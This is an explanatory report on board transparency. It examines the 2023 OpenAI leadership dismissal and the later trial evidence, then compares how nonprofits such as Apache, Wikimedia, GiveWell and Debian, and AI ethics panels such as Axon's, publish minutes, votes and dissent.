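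A company spokesperson did not immediately reply when Associated Press (2023) asked what the lack of candour had been about. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman resigned within hours and posted his resignation note on X. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) listed possible reasons for the dismissal and cited a report that three more people were leaving.

At the trial, McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Her testimony is stronger evidence of what the directors heard than of what the two men said. After the dismissal, hundreds of employees signed an open letter asking the board to bring both men back. Satya Nadella, chief executive of OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, publicly backed Altman.

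Some messages from those days survive between Altman and Murati, whom the board had put in charge on Friday. Fortune quotes an exchange in which Altman asked whether things were moving "directionally good or bad" and Murati answered "Sam this is very bad". *Musk Suit Reveals 2017 Plan to Fold OpenAI Into Tesla*, published by Particle.news, describes other messages in which she told him that the board had chosen Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. The public was still waiting for an explanation at the time.

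The directors had to argue their case in private. Sutskever described one meeting in a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony). According to *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent, and he disagreed with her.

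The remaining directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever confirmed this in his trial testimony, which Reuters covered in *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. He feared that OpenAI would collapse, and voted to reinstate Altman. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever then left the board.

The dismissal might have been reversed even after a fuller announcement. Employees had shares that could lose their value, and by the weekend the executives were arguing about whether OpenAI would survive rather than whether Altman had been honest. But employees deciding whether to sign the open letter had no specific allegation to weigh against those worries.

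### The review that stayed out of writing

A special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review the dismissal. The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, executives and advisers. On 8 March 2024, OpenAI published a short summary of their findings.

WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not to concern about product safety, security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. It found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

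This ended sixteen weeks of speculation about worse misconduct by Altman. But Gerut (2024) noted in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust or how it led to the dismissal.

Two of WilmerHale's findings are also hard to reconcile. It concluded that the board's announcement, which cited a "deliberative review process", had accurately described the decision and the reasons for it, but it also found that the board had not made a full inquiry. Both descriptions could be fair, since Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, but also called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Dated minutes would show how much of that year the directors had spent deliberating.

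Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that WilmerHale had produced no written report. Farrow said in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the departing directors had demanded the investigation as a condition of leaving. He and Marantz confirmed that WilmerHale had delivered its findings only in oral briefings. The public got a press release of about 800 words. Farrow contrasted this with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which led to hundreds of published pages.

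One of OpenAI's new directors thought no written report was needed. Lawyers could defend that view with the same concerns about discovery and privilege that lead them to recommend short minutes.

The decision also caused a problem inside the company. The new board said it had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. D'Angelo sat on both this board and the one that had dismissed Altman, but without a report, neither outsiders nor a director who joins OpenAI today can see what changed between November and March. That director would have to rely on what colleagues and lawyers remember of the briefings, or on any notes they kept.

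### What the lawsuit brought out

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. The trial took place in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in Oakland, in April and May 2026, and was far more open than OpenAI's own governance had been. The court's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required the lawyers to make every admitted exhibit public by 3 p.m. each day. From 4 May, anyone could also listen to the hearings live.

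The most detailed account of the case against Altman is a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the independent directors before the dismissal. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He testified that the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for it, and that most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

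Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The memo still became available to Musk's lawyers, who questioned Sutskever about it on 1 October 2025, almost two years after the dismissal.

The memo proves that Sutskever made these accusations at the time, but not that they were true. It included claims about how Altman had left the startup investor Y Combinator and how Brockman had left the payments company Stripe. Sutskever said he had heard both from Murati, who was relaying another executive's account of Altman's departure. He did not check the Altman claim with that executive and could not name anyone else he had checked it with. He also never asked Brockman about Stripe because, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

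Other witnesses supported parts of the picture from their own experience:

- McCauley, who had joined the board in 2018, testified about "repeated crisis events" and said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them.
- Toner testified that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).
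- Murati said that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports.

Altman rejected these descriptions. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" and criticised how the board had handled his removal. In testimony quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he said there had been "misunderstandings", but "I was not trying to deceive the board."

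Press coverage of this evidence concentrated on testimony, text messages and the memo, and included little about minutes or written consents. When a lawyer asked Sutskever when the board used to meet, he couldn't remember exactly but said the dates could be determined. The directors could hardly have dismissed Altman by unanimous written consent, because he and Brockman were on the board. According to Gerut, the board acted at a virtual meeting. One would expect the minutes of that meeting to contain the resolution, the vote and any reasons.

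In early May, *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) identified no "smoking-gun document". Without one, the jurors had to judge character, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said the trial came down to whom they would believe.

In his interview, Farrow also mentioned a director who had apparently wanted to vote against converting OpenAI from its original nonprofit form. If the board had published named votes, the public would know how that director finally voted.

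### Did a model skip the safety board?

The *deployment safety board* was an internal OpenAI group that reviewed new models before release. It was separate from the board of directors and predated the Safety and Security Committee. The dispute about it concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, less than two weeks before the dismissal.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Murati gave the most direct evidence. According to Futurism, she testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". A section of Sutskever's memo appears to cover the same episode. In its heading, he accuses Altman of lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive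 who Sutskever believed was general counsel at the time.

Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever said he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. In 2023 he had thought he knew, but he was relying only on what Murati had told him and had never spoken to Kwon about it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

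There are two allegations here, and they need different evidence. The first is that Altman misreported the lawyers' opinion, which he could have done even if the model had then passed a full review. The second is that the model did not pass one, which would be a failure of the safety process whether or not he had lied to anyone. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify on nonprofit governance, was asked to assume that Molo's version was true. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

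The episode also helps explain WilmerHale's finding that product safety did not cause the dismissal. The directors had received an allegation about a safety review, but they may have treated it as evidence about Altman's honesty rather than the model's dangers. If they had written down their reasons, readers could check this. The public read in March 2024 that safety was not the reason, and learned only from Sutskever's deposition, taken in October 2025, that the memo behind the dismissal had a section on the safety board.

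The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law should require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. Such a committee would have put the review closer to the directors, but it could have settled this dispute only if it had also kept a dated list of the models it reviewed.

### The verdict and a request from Congress

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that the statute of limitations barred Musk's claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains. They found that he had missed the three-year limit for suing. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day and said she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

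The verdict therefore settled none of the disputes about Altman's conduct, including whether he had misled his directors. The jurors also did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

The limitation defence also gives organisations a selfish reason to publish their decisions. Time limits for suing often run from when the claimant knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong. A company that publishes a decision can more easily prove that date.

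During the trial, James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), also asked for records. In a letter of 8 May, he cited press reports that directors had known too little about Altman's personal investments to judge his conflicts of interest. The new board had reportedly set up an audit committee to review such conflicts but disclosed no details of its work. Comer asked for a briefing and all documents since 2015 about the audit committee and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies, both by 22 May.

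OpenAI had announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024, on the same day as WilmerHale's summary. The summary doesn't mention conflicts of interest, so readers cannot tell whether the change addressed something that had worried the old board. Comer's letter did not oblige OpenAI to publish anything it gave the committee, although OpenAI had once offered its conflict-of-interest policy to anyone who asked.

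### What a record made at the time would have settled

Some of these disputes are about events that an ordinary office record could prove. Others would survive any amount of paperwork.

| Dispute | Evidence so far | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did GPT-4 Turbo go through the deployment safety board? | Molo's contention. Sutskever testified that he did not know | The safety board's dated list of reviews |
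| Did OpenAI's lawyers say the model could skip review? | Murati's testimony, and screenshots in Sutskever's memo | The lawyers' advice, or a written confirmation that they gave none |
| Did the directors learn of ChatGPT's launch from social media? | Toner's testimony | Board agendas and papers from before the launch |
| How long did the directors deliberate over Altman? | The 2023 announcement and WilmerHale's summary, which are documents, and Sutskever's testimony | Dated minutes of the directors' meetings |
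| Did Altman intend to deceive the board? | Testimony from former colleagues that he lied or misled them, and his denial | Probably nothing, since minutes record what people said and not what they intended |

OpenAI could have kept every record in the right-hand column without publishing any of them. These records might have helped Altman as much as his critics. If GPT-4 Turbo did go through the safety board, a one-line entry with a date would have disproved a serious allegation before Sutskever put it in a memo.

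A private file would not have helped the directors in November 2023, however. They needed something to show employees and investors that weekend.

### What publishing the allegations would have cost

Publishing the memo itself could have exposed the directors to defamation suits. American law generally protects good-faith statements between people who share a legitimate interest in the subject, such as board members discussing their chief executive, but that protection doesn't cover a press release. Because Altman was so prominent, he would probably have had to prove that the directors knew a claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Courts don't usually treat a failure to check as reckless on its own, but less famous employees named in the memo would have had less to prove.

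The stronger objection to publishing the memo is fairness. WilmerHale found that the board gave Altman no opportunity to answer its concerns. If the directors had published the memo on 17 November, the public would have read claims about his and Brockman's earlier careers that nobody had checked with either man. A later correction would have reached fewer people. To publish responsibly, the directors would have had to investigate the allegations first, then show them to Altman and include his reply.

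Publication would also have exposed Murati. Most of the screenshots came from her while she worked for Altman, and the board was about to put her in charge of employees who largely wanted him back. Executives are less likely to hand over their messages if they expect the board to publish them.

Sutskever's disappearing email shows that fear of exposure was already affecting what people wrote down. He was worried about a leak while the discussions were still going on, so the email doesn't show that a policy of publishing minutes later would have silenced him. In another example, Comer's letter cites a news report that OpenAI employees avoided a Slack channel about a possible investment of roughly $500 million in Helion, a fusion company in which Altman had a stake, because they worried that their words might end up in court. OpenAI had no policy of publishing such discussions, so keeping them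 private was not enough to make those employees feel safe writing.

The directors could have published an example more specific than their two vague sentences without releasing the memo. Toner's account of ChatGPT's launch concerned what the board had or hadn't been told, so the directors could have checked it against their own inboxes without needing Murati's screenshots or third-hand stories about Y Combinator. Published alongside Altman's reply, it would have let employees judge for themselves what "not consistently candid" meant.

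## Nonprofits that publish minutes and votes

OpenAI's directors had almost nothing ready to show the public when they dismissed Altman. Some nonprofits would already have had records online, because their boards publish them routinely. The Apache Software Foundation, an American nonprofit that looks after free software written largely by volunteers, has done so for longer than most, and its archive of board minutes goes back to 1999.

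### A month in Apache's minutes

Apache's nine directors normally meet on the third Wednesday of the month. They approve the minutes of each meeting at the next one, so the public usually waits about a month to read them, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Board Meetings Schedule*. The foundation's members may be able to read a private draft before then. Approval sometimes takes longer. The minutes of 17 June 2026 were public by 15 July, but the directors did not approve the March minutes until that June meeting.

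Most of the record is written before the meeting, in reports by officers and project leaders that the board usually approves as submitted. The minutes add the attendance, the full text of each resolution, the result of the vote and a list of tasks for named directors. Apache Software Foundation's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026) for June list 83 projects due to report and mark 19 of them "No report was submitted". One director's task was to ask a project about its use of AI-written code. Anyone can look up which reports never reached Apache's board, whereas a judge had to infer from the absence of any mention that Blue Bell's board received no listeria reports.

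The minutes record much less of what directors said. In June, seven projects' reports "required further discussion", and the minutes list directors' usernames beside each project but don't describe the discussion.

A proposal about AI shows how much an outsider can learn by reading several months together.

| Meeting in 2026 | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| 20 May | The treasurer asks whether to track spending on a Responsible AI Initiative separately, after a one-time contribution of $1.5 million |
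| 17 June | The directors table (postpone) a proposal to appoint a vice president for responsible AI and a committee of 16 |
| 15 July | They table it again |
| 22 July | A special meeting creates the vice president's post but no committee |
| 19 August | The board takes up a budget for the vice president |

The job also changed. Under the June text, which Apache printed in full in *Create the Responsible AI Executive Committee* (2026), the vice president and the committee would have given Apache's projects access to AI models and tools. Three of the nine directors were on the proposed committee. The July resolution appointed the same man, Jeff Genender, but made him responsible for policies on how the foundation uses AI. The Apache Software Foundation's *Special Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that all six directors who attended voted in favour and that the meeting lasted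 seven minutes.

The minutes don't record why the directors postponed the first version or who wanted it changed. But they do include the committee that was never created, which a press release about Genender's appointment would probably have left out. Publishing failed proposals is one of the most useful things Apache does, and no AI developer does this in its announcements. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee published its agendas and results this way, readers would know which models it had delayed.

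It is harder to say how outsiders use Apache's archive. Its most interested readers are probably the foundation's own volunteers, who can see what the board wants from their projects. Competitors, regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers would read an AI company's minutes. Apache also gives its software away, so it has few commercial secrets to keep out of the record. Its long run of minutes shows that a board can publish every month and still function, but not that a company facing greater commercial and legal risks could do so without more harm to itself.

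### Whether to name the dissenters

In May 2019 the Apache Software Foundation's directors considered publishing how each of them voted. The two options in the foundation's *Publishing of vote records* (2019) were to make every director's votes public or to show them in confidence to the foundation's members.

*Board Votes And Consensus* (2019) describes a two-day meeting in Chicago where the Apache Software Foundation's directors discussed disagreement. Past boards had tended to avoid split votes, which they took as a sign that they needed to talk more. There were "many nods of agreement" to the convention that all directors support a decision once the board has made it, however they voted. Someone suggested letting directors vote "+0" or "-0" to accept a proposal without fully agreeing or disagreeing, although Delaware law recognises only yes, no and abstain. Tom Pappas, an executive officer,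 confirmed that the same law does not require a board to make names public. The directors also discussed keeping separate public and private minutes, and Craig Russell suggested that dissenters use the foundation's mailing lists instead.

They reached no decision, but Daniel Ruggeri agreed to start a discussion on the mailing lists. A month later, the Apache Software Foundation's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2019) for June still listed that task with no progress recorded.

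At the same June meeting, the directors approved the annual budget unanimously. They also took an informal poll on one item in it, a project to mark the foundation's anniversary, and the minutes record each director's vote. Myrle Krantz voted -1, Joan Touzet voted -0.5, Danny Angus abstained and the rest voted +1. A reader who saw only the formal vote would have concluded that everyone was happy with the budget.

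Later practice was looser than either option. When the board replaced the leader of a database project in July 2024, the Apache Software Foundation's *AGE* (2024) recorded that two directors abstained, one voted no and the others voted yes, and it gave the dissenters' first names. In another vote, to fill a board vacancy, the foundation recorded one abstention without a name.

The question in 2019 mattered only for split votes, which the board tried to avoid. Publishing the minutes may have encouraged this, but volunteer software projects often value consensus for its own sake, and Apache has no comparable period when its minutes were secret.

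Other software foundations readily name directors in their voting records. OpenStack (2019) listed the 16 directors who voted by email to approve a set of technical guidelines. Plone Foundation (2026) named the one director who abstained from approving the previous meeting's minutes. Neither vote was likely to put anyone's job or friendships at risk, so these examples are a poor test of whether directors would dissent by name when the stakes are high.

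### Wikimedia's removal of a trustee

On 28 December 2015, the board of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, removed James Heilman, a trustee elected by Wikipedia's volunteers. Heilman announced his removal on a public mailing list. Within the hour, the board's chair had confirmed the news and the foundation's lawyers had posted the resolution, according to The Signpost's *The crisis at New Montgomery Street* (2016). Eight trustees voted for removal. Heilman and Dariusz Jemielniak, another trustee from the volunteer community, voted against it.

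The Wikipedian's *The Crisis at New Montgomery Street* reproduces the operative text, a single sentence that removes Heilman from the board and its committees and gives no reason. The bylaws let a majority of trustees remove a colleague "with or without cause". *WMF Board dismisses community-elected trustee* (2015), in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper The Signpost, reports that a foundation spokesperson would not tell the paper whether Heilman had disclosed confidential information.

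Volunteers therefore knew who was responsible for the decision but not the reasons for it, so they speculated. The board later issued a statement, which Heilman described as an attempt to discredit him and distract people from the underlying issues. The Signpost (2016) also reported that the trustees had apparently not clearly decided whether they were removing him with or without cause. By late January he was threatening to publish emails from his time on the board unless the trustees could justify their secrecy. According to press reports collected in The Signpost's *In the media* (2016), Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder and also a trustee, dismissed Heilman's claims with an obscenity.

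Boards often keep the reasons for a removal private to protect the person removed. That argument was weak here because Heilman himself was asking for the reasons. The trustees may still have owed confidentiality to other people, such as staff who had spoken to him. They could have said so at the start and described in one line the kind of misconduct they alleged, so that Heilman could answer a specific charge.

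The volunteers did act on the next vote. On 6 January 2016 the board unanimously approved the appointment of Arnnon Geshuri, a former Google personnel executive, so no trustee could claim to have opposed him. Emails released in a court case had shown him taking part in an arrangement that kept Google from recruiting Apple's staff. Volunteers held a vote of no confidence in him, which was not binding (Fortune, 2016), and he left the board before the end of January. Heilman regained a seat in the volunteers' 2017 election.

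Wikipedia's volunteers are unusually well placed to respond like this. They elect some of the trustees, produce most of what the foundation is known for, and have their own newspaper. The users of an AI model have none of these advantages, so published votes might have much less effect on an AI developer's board. The episode is also famous because it went badly, so it can't show how often published votes caused no trouble. Nor can it show whether the trustees would have voted differently in secret.

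### GiveWell's papers and recordings

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, has published papers from its board meetings since its founding in 2007. For years it also published recordings, which come close to the fullest of the five levels.

GiveWell checked each recording and cut remarks that were trivial but easy to misread, broke a promise of confidentiality, concerned individual staff or job candidates, or touched on legal matters. It disclosed how much it cut. It removed three passages totalling about nine minutes from one meeting's recording and sixteen totalling about 26 minutes from another's. The published recording of the second meeting runs for almost 78 minutes. If that length excludes the cuts, listeners missed about a quarter of the meeting.

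At least one outsider wrote a rough transcript of a recording. In *June 2016 GiveWell board meeting*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective charity, the writer complained about the audio format but thought some directors challenged GiveWell's two leaders better than many published critics did. Three directors resigned in April 2019, and in late May Milan Griffes reported in the discussion *Why did three GiveWell board members resign in April 2019?* (2019) that the April recording was not online. GiveWell replied that it planned to publish the recording and that doing so often took several months. It would not say whether anyone had asked the three to resign.

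In April 2021 GiveWell announced that it had stopped publishing audio recordings of its board meetings. *Update on Board meeting transparency* explained that the audio added little to most readers' understanding and that removing sensitive passages took time. GiveWell also suspected that recording meetings for publication had "imposed minor costs on the quality of the discussions".

That last remark is weak evidence against openness. GiveWell suspected the drawback without measuring it, called it minor, and wrote more about the recordings' limited benefits.

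In place of the recordings, GiveWell now publishes the papers it sends directors before meetings, along with directors' written questions and the staff's written answers. It tries to put nearly everything directors need to know into those papers. For most readers this is probably better than an hour of audio, because written questions are easier to find and written answers are harder to fudge.

But directors now spend the meeting mainly on questions that the written answers did not resolve. They are most likely to disagree with management during these discussions, but outsiders can no longer listen and have to rely on the minutes.

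GiveWell still publishes the minutes and papers of its meetings. It posted those for October 2025 in January 2026, with the redacted papers labelled as such (GiveWell, 2026). It posted the August 2025 papers faster, in September, but withheld a summary of the organisation's risks, which it listed by title and marked "unpublished" (GiveWell, 2025). An AI developer would also want to withhold its risk papers in many cases, but if it listed them this way, a regulator or journalist would at least know what to ask for.

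Donors choose GiveWell largely because they trust its research, and openness is part of what it offers them. This gives GiveWell a good reason to put up with the inconvenience of publishing, so we can learn little from its experience about boards whose funders don't care about openness.

### Crossref's summaries

In 2026, Crossref, a nonprofit that registers permanent identifiers for scholarly articles, began publishing summaries of its board meetings. It already published the board's resolutions, and added the summaries because directors also discuss matters that never lead to a resolution. Crossref's *Introducing board meeting summaries, starting with the January 2026 meeting* (2026) describes the summaries as part of a continuing effort to be more transparent.

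The summaries don't identify speakers. Crossref's board follows the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard at a meeting but not who said it. The board also holds closed sessions on confidential matters, which it says take up less than half of its time.

The first summary covers a one-hour online meeting on 22 January. It names the newly elected officers and reports that the board updated the limits on who can approve spending, but it doesn't give the new limits, any vote counts or any objections. Readers learn almost nothing about what the directors thought, so the directors have little reason to hold back. January's business was mostly routine, and a better test will come when the directors disagree about something that matters to Crossref's members and the writer of the summary has to decide whether to mention it.

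GNOME, which supports a free desktop for computers, requires its board secretary to keep a private record of each confidential decision and the deliberations behind it. The board approves this record together with the draft minutes. The secretary may publish a summary of a confidential topic only if someone proposes it during the meeting and nobody there objects. Directors therefore know by the end of the meeting what the public will read, and the board has a full account if a court later asks for one.

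### Debian's retreat from public ballots

Debian is a volunteer project that produces a free operating system. Its members, called developers, vote on important questions by ranking the options. For years Debian published each voter's name and ranking after these votes, but it kept ballots secret in leadership elections.

In 2021, Debian held a vote on how to respond to Richard Stallman's return to the board of the Free Software Foundation, which he had founded. Stallman had resigned in 2019 after his comments about a sexual abuse case. Several Debian developers said they were uncomfortable voting because their names and rankings would be public. Desde Linux's *Debian developers approved the possibility of secret voting* attributes their discomfort to fear of harassment by Stallman's supporters or opponents.

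In early 2022 Debian voted on three proposals about ballot secrecy. Sam Hartman proposed to hide voters' names and to change several rules about how the project's secretary runs votes. He cited the view of many in the discussion that secret ballots would more accurately reflect what developers wanted. Judit Foglszinger's proposal kept the secrecy but dropped most of the other changes. It still required Debian to publish enough detail for anyone to check the result, and to let developers confirm that their own votes were included.

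Holger Levsen proposed keeping votes public. He thought a vote could not be both secret and fully transparent, and objected that a system only some people could check would be undemocratic. He also warned that the promise might never be carried out, since developers had once voted to publish the archive of a private mailing list and nobody had done it.

The two secrecy proposals changed Debian's constitution, so each needed three developers to rank it above "None of the above" for every one who ranked it below. Debian's *General Resolution* (2022) gives the figures.

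| Proposal | Ranked above "None of the above" | Ranked below | Ratio | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret votes and wider changes | 149 | 94 | 1.59 | 3 |
| Secret votes with checking | 185 | 61 | 3.03 | 3 |
| Keep votes public | 163 | 68 | 2.40 | More than 1 |

Foglszinger's proposal then beat Levsen's by 142 to 107, and Roeckx (2022), the project secretary, announced it as the winner. If one developer had ranked "None of the above" above Foglszinger's proposal instead of below it, the ratio between the two would have fallen to 184 to 62, or 2.97. The proposal would then have failed and public voting would have stayed.

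Debian's 2022 vote on whether to allow secret ballots was itself public. *Draft ballot voting secrecy GR* (2022) warned developers that their names and choices would be published once voting closed, so those who most wanted secrecy had to vote for it under their own names. Some may have chosen not to vote, so the result may understate support for secrecy. Only about a quarter of Debian's 1,023 developers expressed a preference between the two leading proposals, though people skip votes for many reasons. Felix Lechner, a candidate for project leader who had formally backed the winning proposal, called for the vote to be rerun. Debian's constitution had no procedure for that, according to LWN's *Debian decides to allow secret votes*.

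After making votes secret, Debian still had to publish the ballots, without names, in enough detail for others to recount them. Hartman's proposal mentioned a planned trial of Belenios, an online voting system that uses cryptography to keep ballots secret while letting voters check them.

The Stallman vote is strong evidence that named votes can frighten people, because the complaints came from voters in a real dispute. It is weaker evidence that names changed the outcome, because the vote was not repeated by secret ballot and the complaints do not show how many developers did not vote or changed their rankings.

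The Debian example also has limited bearing on a board. Debian's developers vote on their own behalf, as citizens do in an election, and owe nobody an explanation, whereas directors vote on behalf of others. A member of an AI developer's safety committee could face the same harassment over a controversial release. That risk is a good reason to protect home addresses or delay publication for a few weeks, but a weaker reason to permanently withhold the names of those who approved the release.

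### AI software foundations

PyTorch, a set of tools for building neural networks, began at Facebook, now Meta. In 2022 Meta handed it to the new PyTorch Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) promised that a diverse board, with members from companies such as AMD, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, would make decisions "in a transparent and open manner".

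Outsiders can follow PyTorch's technical work closely. The PyTorch Foundation says that anyone in the community can attend its technical council's meetings. The core maintainers, who settle disputes about the software, promised in PyTorch's *Core Maintainer Meeting Aug 15th, 2025* (2025) to post their minutes on a public forum. The governing board is less open. The foundation's charter requires the board's chair to submit minutes for its approval, but the foundation does not appear to publish them, so the public can more easily learn why the maintainers rejected a new module than how the member companies' representatives voted on the budget.

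LF AI & Data, another part of the Linux Foundation, hosts a range of AI projects and has a similar division. Its technical council publishes minutes that name the people who propose and second each motion. The minutes of a March 2024 meeting also list their affiliations, and show that someone from IBM proposed approving the previous minutes (LF AI & Data Foundation, 2024). Nobody objected or abstained.

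The council's more important votes may not be final. In December 2020 it approved Pyro, a tool for building statistical models, and LF AI & Data Foundation (2020) noted that the governing board would probably vote on it in February. The draft minutes list Pyro under "Incubation Proposal", but the resolution beneath that heading approves it as a "Graduate" project, a more advanced stage. Any reader can spot the mismatch and ask about it, whereas probably only the governing board's members would notice a similar error in that board's minutes.

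The foundation behind Jupyter, software that many AI researchers use to write and run code, publishes minutes from its governing board. According to Jupyter's *Meetings and minutes*, the board keeps one set in its own files and approves a separate set for the public after each meeting. Apache's directors discussed a similar arrangement in 2019. Having two sets lets a board keep a full internal record without publishing all of it, but outsiders can't tell how much the public set omits unless the board marks the gaps, as GiveWell does.

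## AI ethics panels that published advice and dissent

The nonprofits in the previous section published the records of boards that could make decisions. Several technology companies and a British police force have set up panels of outsiders to advise them on AI and related technology, and have let them publish some of their conclusions. Most had no power to stop anything, so they are a good test of whether publicity can substitute for formal power.

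| Panel | Task | What it could publish without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Axon's AI Ethics Board, until 2022 | Advise a maker of police equipment on civil rights | Comments on products that Axon had already made public |
| DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers, 2016–2018 | Scrutinise a company's work with British hospitals | Almost anything, though from 2018 with five working days' notice |
| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, 2019 | Advise on the ethics of Google's AI | Nothing appeared before Google closed it |
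| West Midlands data ethics committee, since 2019 | Advise a police force on its data tools | Minutes and advice, without operationally sensitive details |
| Meta's Oversight Board, since 2020 | Rule on individual posts and recommend policies | Decisions with reasons |

When a panel publishes its advice, the company may change course or stop showing the panel its plans. The public may also learn that the experts disagreed with the company or with each other. All of these happened at Axon within about a week.

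### Axon's Taser drone

Axon makes the Taser, an electric-shock weapon, and is the largest American producer of police body cameras. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, staffed its ethics board. In its first report, in 2019, the board advised against adding face recognition to body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board* lists a second report that October, in which the board called for regulation of automated licence plate readers as Axon was preparing to sell them.

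In 2021 Axon told its AI ethics board that it planned a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes what the board did over the following year. The board considered only one use, in which police would otherwise have to shoot an armed person because it was too dangerous to get close enough to use an ordinary Taser. It then designed the strictest trial it could. For example, a supervisor would have to confirm that firing was lawful before the drone could fire, and the public could later watch video of each use.

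The board voted 8–4 against even this trial. Supporters thought the safeguards were strong enough, given that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. Opponents doubted that the safeguards would hold up in practice. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and officers dismissed by one often find work at another. The public eventually learned the tally and the reasons, but not how each member voted.

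On 2 June 2022, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced a much more ambitious plan. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, it proposed stationing Taser drones in schools, guided by networks of cameras. The board had never evaluated this use and heard about the plan only shortly before the public did. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the board, said he had "begged" Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult the board first, as its operating principles required, according to NCJA, an American criminal justice association.

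Four days later, nine members resigned and published their reasons under their names. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) also revealed the 8–4 vote against the trial. The signatories included Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI. Since only eight members had voted against the trial, at least one of the nine who resigned must have supported it. That person was willing to accept an armed police drone under strict conditions, but would not stay on the board after the company ignored its promise to consult.

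Axon paused the project. Friedman and colleagues attribute the pause to the resignations, but the plan had also drawn criticism elsewhere. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) quotes Axon's explanation that it had meant the announcement to start a conversation. The public row probably made some difference, since an 8–4 vote in private had not stopped Smith from announcing the plan and he had been defending it to the press days before the pause.

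Axon still supported armed drones after the pause. By January 2023, Smith said the company was talking to teachers and policymakers to build acceptance for them. Later that year Axon bought a maker of military drones, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). It also replaced the board. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board*, describe the new body as a council that comments on a limited number of products "through a racial equity and ethics lens".

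### What Axon's members were free to publish

The members of Axon's ethics board could explain their resignations in 2022 largely because Axon had announced the drone. Their non-disclosure agreements covered unannounced products but let them discuss anything Axon had made public. Axon had also agreed to let the board publish a full report on its decision. If Axon had gone ahead with the drone without announcing it and had withdrawn permission for the report, the members could still have resigned, but they could not have given most of their reasons.

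Their report is also an imperfect record of the board's disagreement. Only four board members had supported the trial, so at least five of the report's nine authors from the board had voted against it. The report gives the supporters' case one respectful paragraph and the opponents' case several pages. It is described as a composite of views rather than any one member's reasoning, so readers can't tell whether the supporters would have put their case differently. The four supporters could have written their own paragraph without giving their names.

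Axon followed the earlier advice on face recognition for longer, but not permanently. In December 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing body cameras that could match faces against watch lists of about 7,000 people. Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes the test as a limited trial of whether the technology works. About fifty officers wore the cameras and were not told about matches, which the force analysed afterwards.

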